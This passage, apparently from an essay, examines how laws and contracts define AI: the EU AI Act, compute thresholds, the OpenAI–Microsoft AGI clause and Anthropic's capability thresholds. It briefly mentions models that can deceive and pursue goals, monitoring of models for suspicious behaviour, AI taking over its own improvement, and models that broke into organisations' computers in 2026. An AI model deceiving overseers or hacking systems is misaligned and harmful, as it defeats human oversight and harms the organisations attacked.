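| Objective | The set temperature | Winning | The user's task |
| Infers how to generate outputs | No | Disputable | Yes |
| Can influence an environment | The room | The game | Files, websites, sometimes robots |
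| AI system? | No | Probably not | Yes |

Franklin and Graesser accepted the thermostat as an autonomous agent, but it isn't an AI system under the Act, because a person wrote the rule that turns on the heating below a certain temperature. A thermostat that used months of data to predict when a family comes home would probably qualify, although it does much the same job.

The chess program is harder to classify. The European Commission counts searching, and reasoning from knowledge that experts have encoded, among AI techniques. Shannon's program fits that description, since it looks ahead and scores positions by values that people gave to the pieces. But the Commission also uses a chess program of this kind to illustrate "classical heuristics", which it says may fall outside the definition because they don't learn from data and may adapt poorly. Early medical expert systems such as MYCIN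 didn't learn from data either, yet the Commission calls them a prominent example of AI, and it's hard to see what principle would include them but exclude Shannon's program.

The Commission's official guidance on mathematical optimisation suggests that many years of established use can indicate that a system does only "basic data processing". A system's age may therefore affect whether it counts as AI, which is close to Tesler's joke that AI is whatever nobody has done yet.

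The language-model agent is an easy case, because the Commission names language models as an example of systems that learn from data. But a spam filter is an AI system too, so the definition doesn't separate a powerful agent from a trivial program. Its purpose is only to determine whether the Act can apply, and the duties then depend mostly on what people use the system for. The Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to face no requirements, so the puzzle about chess has no practical consequences.

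The definition would affect software that ranks job applicants. Suppose one employer's staff write a fixed table of points for qualifications and experience, and another trains a program on its past hiring decisions. Both might reject the same people unfairly, but only the second is clearly using an AI system. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025), a law firm's commentary, criticises the definition for leaving many questions unanswered although large fines depend on it. These fines can reach 7 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover for prohibited practices, and 3 per cent for breaches of the rules on high-risk systems.

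### Counting operations

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and uses computing power to identify the most capable of them. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 operations, each roughly one addition or multiplication. Duties for such models began to apply in August 2025. American rules have used a threshold ten times as high. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced models, took effect in January 2026 with the same threshold.

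Engineers estimate the number of operations needed to train a model by multiplying the number of its adjustable values by the number of words and word-pieces in its training text, and then by six. A model with 200 billion adjustable values, trained on 20 trillion words and word-pieces, needs about 2.4 × 10^25 operations, which is above the European threshold and below the Californian one.

A developer can calculate whether a model will cross a threshold like this before training begins, while a test of ability requires a trained model. Nobody has to agree on what intelligence is to apply the threshold. But computing power is a useful stand-in for ability only while the two are correlated. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations today could be matched in two years with about 10^25.

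In December 2026, Anthropic gave the strongest evidence so far that training compute is no longer a reliable measure of capability. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, quotes the further statement that many used "considerably less", and adds that the count includes reinforcement learning after the first stage of training.

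One reply to backslashN points out that "most" leaves open the possibility that Anthropic's strongest models used more than 10^26 FLOPs. If so, the Californian threshold still covers the models that matter most, at least for now. But weaker models can also be dangerous. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, warned that a rule based on 10^26 alone could miss capable models. McCandlish said the threshold had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, outside the rules.

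Anthropic called SB 53's threshold of 10^26 training operations a starting point when it supported the bill, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains its models more efficiently. A general fault of compute thresholds is that, of two equally capable models, the one trained with less computing is more likely to fall below the threshold.

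backslashN worries about international agreements as well. Under one proposal, developers could safely publish better training methods because inspectors would monitor every cluster of computers large enough to exploit them. If a much smaller cluster is enough, inspectors would have to find far more of them.

Kaplan discusses a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that developers agree on limits based partly on *pretraining loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. People often express this loss as perplexity. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. Developers would promise not to cross each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Loss comes closer to measuring ability than a count of operations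 does, because it reflects improvements in method. But it doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning, which is where models learn to write software and solve scientific problems, so Kaplan thinks developers would need to use other measures too.

### AGI as a term in a contract

OpenAI and Microsoft tried to make commercial rights depend on the arrival of general intelligence. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This was clear enough as a statement of what the company hoped to build, but the definition also had to work as a legal term after Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019 and became its preferred partner for selling its "pre-AGI technologies".

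Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, follows the later changes, which the table sets out.

| Date | What counted as AGI | Who decided | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Apparently the charter's definition | OpenAI's board | Microsoft's commercial rights didn't extend to AGI |
| 2023, as reported | Systems able to earn early investors their maximum profits, about $100 billion | Not disclosed | Limits on Microsoft's rights |
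| October 2025 | Not published | OpenAI, subject to an expert panel | Revenue sharing and Microsoft's exclusive rights ended |
| February 2026 | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| April 2026 | No longer relevant to payments | Nobody | Payments run to 2030 whatever OpenAI builds |

The charter's wording was a poor basis for a contract. According to a column in The Daily Star, it is unclear how anyone could establish that a system outperforms people at most economically valuable work without first using it across the economy, which law or ethics might delay. The economic value of many jobs is also hard to define. OpenAI stood to gain from announcing AGI, while Microsoft stood to lose.

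The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes the profit figure, which The Information reported in December 2024, as an addition to the charter's wording, so a system would have had to meet both conditions. The figure looks more exact, but somebody would have had to forecast the profits, because the documents quoted by Willison refer to the *ability* to generate them. OpenAI didn't then expect its first annual profit until 2029. Profit also depends on competitors and prices, so a price war could have delayed a system from qualifying as AGI by years, even if the software stayed the same.

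In the October 2025 agreement with Microsoft, OpenAI (2025) kept the right to declare AGI but accepted that a panel of independent experts would have to verify it. The agreement also made the declaration less important, because Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products until 2032, including models built after AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. Microsoft could now pursue AGI by itself, but if it used OpenAI's technology to do so before any declaration, its models had to stay within limits on computing power, which the companies could check by counting operations.

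Six months later, OpenAI and Microsoft removed AGI from the payment terms altogether. Under the new terms in OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership*, OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of revenue until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft's licence still runs to 2032 but is no longer exclusive. Willison infers that the AGI clause no longer applies, which seems right, since a date and a cap now limit the payments instead. The same month, OpenAI published a new statement of principles. In *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), heise online interprets the statement as giving AGI less weight than the charter did.

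When Greg Brockman said in September 2026 that AGI was here, no payment depended on whether he was right. A year earlier, a formal declaration of AGI could have set off a dispute worth billions of dollars.

### Naming the dangerous ability

In their safety policies, AI companies instead choose an ability that could lead to a catastrophe and say what they will do if a model acquires it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes how testers might look for such an ability. They could ask novices to carry out a harmless simulation of the main steps in making a biological weapon, some with a model's help and some without, and measure how much more often the helped group succeeds.

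Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has four such thresholds. A model reaches the lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use a known type of weapon with catastrophic potential. It reaches the higher one if a well-funded team could use it to develop a new weapon without recruiting one of the few hundred specialists who could otherwise do the work. Both thresholds describe what a person could do with the model, and don't require it to have goals, a body or general intelligence.

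The threshold for misaligned AI depends on a system's circumstances as well as its abilities. It applies to systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have at least a moderate capacity to pursue goals and deceive. A system could therefore cross it just by getting more access, which fits the argument that power matters more than intelligence. The threshold also covers much of what the scales of autonomy and efficacy measure.

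The company that builds a model also judges whether the model has crossed a threshold, and can rewrite the threshold. Anthropic put five versions of its policy into effect between February and July 2026. Some revision is sensible when the technology changes this fast, but it makes the thresholds much less like law. The consequences of reaching a threshold have changed too. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally promised to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. The current policy separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it can't commit to the industry-wide measures alone, because if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

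### Twice the rate of progress

The fourth threshold concerns AI that automates research, especially research on AI itself. A model can meet it by being able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Anthropic will also consider the threshold met if it observes or expects the pace of AI progress to double, as long as automation is plausibly a substantial cause and the trend seems likely to accelerate progress further. Anthropic compares that pace with both the pace it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest it had previously sustained over at least three generations of models.

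In Anthropic's example of doubling, developers in a normal year use three times as much computing and their methods become three times as efficient, which together give a ninefold gain. At double the pace, one year brings two years' progress, so the gain is 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* why this is a much higher bar than doubling researchers' productivity. If computing still grows only threefold, better methods have to supply the remaining factor of 27, which is three years of normal improvement in one year. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, so in a simple model where labour and computing matter equally, tripling the rate of discovery with the same computing takes nine times as much labour. Cotra's own estimate is four to nine times as much at first, and perhaps ten times after several months,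 because good ideas get harder to find. These figures are very uncertain, but they show that even a doubling would imply a great deal of automation.

Anthropic was close to the threshold for months before saying it had met it. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company's August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR, a non-profit evaluator that saw the full report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. On 5 November METR published its own investigation, which found that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the investigation, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

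Five days later, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", rather than on observations of current ones. The day before, it had published its assessment that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the assessment covered a single model, while the statement to investors was about where a series of models is heading.

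Allowing expectations to count is sensible, because a test shows faster progress only after the research that produced it is finished, and a company that waited for proof would always act late. The drawback is that outsiders can't check the decision. Zinner points out that Anthropic didn't say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when, and that it had kept some of its forecasts out of METR's public report.

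Meeting the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop. It plans to keep logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or models. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic checks of its models' behaviour, and reports that at least one outside expert will review. These precautions are reasonable, but most of them only monitor the acceleration.

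Anthropic's threshold directly covers the first step of I. J. Good's intelligence explosion, so applying it doesn't require deciding whether the machines surpass people at everything else.

### Should rules mention intelligence at all?

The best argument for leaving intelligence out of rules is that people can apply the rules without it. A court can decide whether an employer used a trained program to reject applicants, and an auditor can count computing operations. Including intelligence proved difficult for OpenAI and Microsoft, even with excellent lawyers and a great deal of money at stake. They spent years changing the terms of their agreement on who would recognise general intelligence and what would follow, and then gave up. A rule about general intelligence would also miss dangerous narrow programs, just as the tests do.

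But each substitute misses some cases. European law can cover the unfair hiring program, but none of Anthropic's thresholds does, and the program is far too small to reach any limit on computing power. A small model that helps a novice make a known pathogen would also fall below the computing limits, and would be detected only if its developer had a policy like Anthropic's and applied it honestly. A large model used only inside the company that built it could speed up AI research without earning the profits specified in Microsoft's contract.

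Lists of dangerous abilities have the same weakness as Weld and Etzioni's list of forbidden harms, which covered only the harms someone had thought to include. None of Anthropic's four thresholds is specifically about hacking, yet its models broke into real organisations' computers in 2026. A critic could fairly say that a general system is dangerous partly because nobody can list in advance everything it will be able to do.

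Another criticism is that the tests are becoming too easy. Companies justify releasing a model partly by showing that it falls below a threshold, and for that they need tasks it can't do. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* warns that few such tasks remain. Once a model passes every test, the results no longer show an upper limit on its abilities. One suggestion in the essay is to use unsolved problems. These would help measure research ability, but a model that fails to prove a new theorem may still be able to help someone make a well-known poison.

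It is also hard to write rules that don't refer to general ability when the danger is that AI will improve at everything. Anthropic doesn't define intelligence, but its research threshold depends on the pace of progress in "aggregate capabilities", which METR measured with an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Legislators would face the same problem if they took up the proposals of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists among them required risk assessments, audits, outside evaluators with the access of employees, and a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Inspectors could enforce the first three without measuring general ability. To enforce the speed limit, they would need an agreed way to measure the pace of progress in general ability, and Epoch's index doesn't match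 the scores that Epoch's own graders gave the two leading models.
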